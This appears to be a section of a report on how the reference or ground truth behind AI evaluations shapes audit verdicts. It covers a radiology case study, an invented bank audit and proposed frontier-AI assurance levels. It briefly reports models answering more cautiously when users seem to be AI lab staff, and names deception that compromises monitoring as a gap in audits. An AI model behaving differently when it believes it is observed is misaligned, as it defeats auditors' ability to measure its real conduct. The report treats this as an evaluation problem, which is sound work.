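Even a reference that measures roughly the right thing may be too unreliable to support a precise score. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months watching managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluate five AI tools in a US hospital's radiology department. Four tools came with an AUC, the chance that a tool scores a random abnormal case higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The fifth, which outlined tumours, had a similar score for how well its outlines overlapped with experts'.

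| Tool | Reported score | Developer's reference | Hospital's reference | What the hospital did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a specialist | One senior specialist's outlines | Explored it further |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Explored it further |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two radiologists' consensus | Explored it further |
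| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist's reading | Left it undecided |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's reading | Left it undecided |

All five tools disappointed the managers in the hospital's own tests. One manager complained that the tumour tool had outlined half the scalp. To find out why, the managers projected their own specialist's outline on the screen and found that it also had patchy areas. Radiologists have several standards for outlining a tumour, which give different results. They also use different atlases to judge bone age, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. One manager admitted having no idea how good the department's experts were at this.

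The mammogram results are particularly hard to interpret because the hospital mostly used a weaker reference than the developer had. Radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on a first mammogram in the US. If a tool found one of those cancers, it would count as a false alarm in a test against one radiologist's reading. One manager concluded that both the model and the radiologist had often been wrong. Biopsies would have been more reliable, but doctors take them only when they suspect cancer, so, as with bail decisions, the outcome is missing for everyone else.

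For the chest X-rays, the managers themselves changed the reference by relabelling one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal". This changed how many cases moved to the front of the queue, even though the patients were the same.

The managers still took three tools further. The department's existing ways of measuring tumours and bone age were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might improve on them. The chest tool only decided which X-rays a radiologist would read first, so a false alarm would do little harm. The quality a reference needs therefore depends on how people will use the tool. Lebovitz and colleagues studied a single department and describe its tests largely through the managers' reactions, so their study is better evidence of how a reference can fail than of how accurate the tools were. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a summary for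 managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, they recommend examining a tool's ground truth before relying on its reported performance.

### One audit with four references

An invented example shows how far the verdict can move when the answers stay the same. Suppose a bank's AI system has answered 1,000 customer questions, and 100 of the answers are wrong. Four auditors check them:

- The first uses a similar AI model, which accepts 60 of the wrong answers and, for simplicity, all the correct ones.
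- The second uses the bank's records, which settle 70% of the answers but give the wrong verdict on 2% of those.
- The third asks a panel of advisers, who make no mistakes, to check a random 200.
- The fourth uses a program that recalculates interest and fees exactly, which covers 30% of the answers.

If the wrong answers are spread evenly, the records cover 70 wrong answers and 630 correct ones. They flag 70 × 0.98 + 630 × 0.02 = 81.2 answers, or 11.6% of the 700. The four reports look like this:

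| Reference | Answers examined | Wrong answers found | False alarms | Error rate reported | Wrong answers not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 4.0% | 60 |
| Records | 700 | 69 | 13 | 11.6% | 31 |
| Human panel | 200 | 20 | 0 | 10.0% | 80 |
| Formal checker | 300 | 30 | 0 | 10.0% | 70 |

Using the similar model as the reference gives the most favorable result, and an auditor who does so can truthfully claim to have examined every answer. The panel's estimate is right on average, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 14%, and the panel did not examine the other 800 answers.

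Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. An AI system might do well on interest calculations and badly on questions about disputed payments. If only 9 of the 300 answers that the program can check are wrong, it will judge all 300 correctly and report an error rate of 3%, but leave the other 91 wrong answers unexamined. Using the records could also favour the bank by making the error rate look too low. If the system had learned and repeated all 14 mistakes in the records, the auditor would find 56 wrong answers instead of 70 and report an error rate of 8%.

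An auditor with all four references would do better to use each one for a different purpose. Suppose the program and the records cover answers independently. The program settles 300 answers and the records settle another 490, which leaves 210. The panel can check 200 of those instead of a random sample. Together, the three references find 30 + 48 + 20 = 98 of the 100 wrong answers, with about 9 false alarms from the records. This assumes that the panel is always right, which is least likely on questions that no record or calculation can settle. A panel that missed the same share of errors as Huang and colleagues' specialists, more than a quarter, would find about 14 of the 20 wrong answers it checks. The panel should also use a few of its 200 judgements to check answers that the records passed.

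All these figures count an answer as wrong only if it contains a false statement. Suppose another 50 answers are accurate but don't mention a fee the customer will have to pay. With the records or the program as the reference, any of these answers they cover would pass. The panel would report 10% if told to judge whether each statement was true, or about 15% if told to judge whether a customer could safely rely on the answer. Both verdicts would be correct, but only the second would help a bank that wants to know whether its customers are getting good advice.

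### The five kinds of reference compared

Planted faults don't appear in the bank's audit because they measure the auditing model rather than the audited system. They could have warned the first auditor not to trust the 4% figure, provided that the tester planted the kind of error that the model tends to accept. The table compares all five kinds of reference as they usually work:

| | Verified records | Later outcomes | Human panels | Formal specifications | Planted faults |
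|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of origin | Yes, if a person recorded the facts directly | Yes | Yes, if members don't use AI | Depends on who wrote the specification | Depends on who chose the faults |
| Independence of error | Usually, unless the system memorised the mistakes | Usually | Partial, since people share misconceptions | Strong if the specification is right | Weak if a similar model planted them |
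| Independence of control | Only if an outsider holds the record | Yes, if an outsider stores the answers and measures the result | Yes, if the auditor picks the members | Yes, if the auditor sets the specification | Yes, if the developer doesn't know where they are |
| Coverage | Facts that someone recorded | Predictions that resolve | Most things a person can judge, but few items | Requirements that someone can state exactly | The kinds of fault that testers think of |
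| Cost | Low per item once the auditor has access | Low for public events, high for laboratory tests | High per item | High to write, low per check | Low to moderate |
| Delay | Little | Days to years | Days to weeks | Little once written | Little |
| Typical failure | Missing or mistaken entries | Too few cases, or cases with no visible outcome | Shared mistakes and defensible disagreements | An omitted requirement | Faults unlike the real ones |

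Validity has no row because it depends on the question, as it did with the hospital bills.

### What proposed audit standards require

The most detailed proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, using confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

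| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The auditors' own tests, plus company statements that they take largely at face value | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal records, interviews and repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
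| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

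The levels mostly rank evidence by how much the auditor has to trust the company, as financial auditors do. In this report's terms, they measure independence of control, not validity. At AAL-2, for instance, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, which can expose invented or cherry-picked results. But if a test has a faulty answer key, repeating it correctly will reproduce the same wrong score.

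Brundage and colleagues want each audit to apply criteria, set in advance, for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, though they acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and make sure that tests measure what they are supposed to. The proposal comes close to requiring auditors to state their reference, but its list of what an audit report should contain includes scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, with no separate entry for the reference behind each conclusion or its error rate.

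One suggested measure of audit quality is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would catch careless auditors, but two careful ones who both judged the hospital software by cost would have agreed that it was fair.

At the end of 2025, practice fell well short of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and that public reports often left out the methods or even the evaluators' names. Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Critics told Krywko that evaluators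 who worked alongside a company's staff would find it hard to criticise them.

Better access also wouldn't solve a problem that the research group Transluce reported in August. Models given the same tasks tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. A test that a model associates with lab staff therefore partly measures how it behaves towards them, while the auditor wants to know how it behaves towards other users.

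Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In the US Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require outside safety reviews, and a top OpenAI executive has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies record events as they happen and someone truly independent verifies the records.

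### Is an audit of procedures enough?

Some audits check what a company does rather than whether its AI system's outputs are right. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. An auditor can do this without knowing the correct answers to any of the questions the AI system handles.

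There is a good case for such audits. Nobody has a reference for whether a new model will contribute to a disaster, and waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose. But an auditor can find out now whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether it released the same model it tested, and whether anyone had the authority to stop the release. Brundage and colleagues add that a company has many models, some used only internally, so a sound verdict on its best-known product can give a false picture of the company's overall risk. Procedures also change more slowly than models, so a verdict on how a company makes decisions may stay useful for months, while one on a model's behaviour can be out of date within days.

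The weakness of this case is that a company can follow a bad procedure perfectly. An audit of the hospital software's development could have confirmed that the developer left out race and used the industry's usual measure of accuracy, but the software would still have passed over sicker Black patients. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking, and that companies may aim at the measure instead of safety. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks or protect AI companies more than people.

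An audit of procedures uses the written procedure as its reference. This reference is valid for showing that the company kept its promises, and most of the objections no longer apply if the auditor claims no more than that. To conclude that the AI system is safe, the auditor also needs evidence about how the system behaves.

The same applies to test results. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion in which a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader can't tell how hard the auditors looked or whether their method would have detected the ability if the system had it. The conclusion would be much more informative if it also included the tasks the auditors set, how they knew the tasks were solvable, and how often the same method had detected the ability in a system known to have it.
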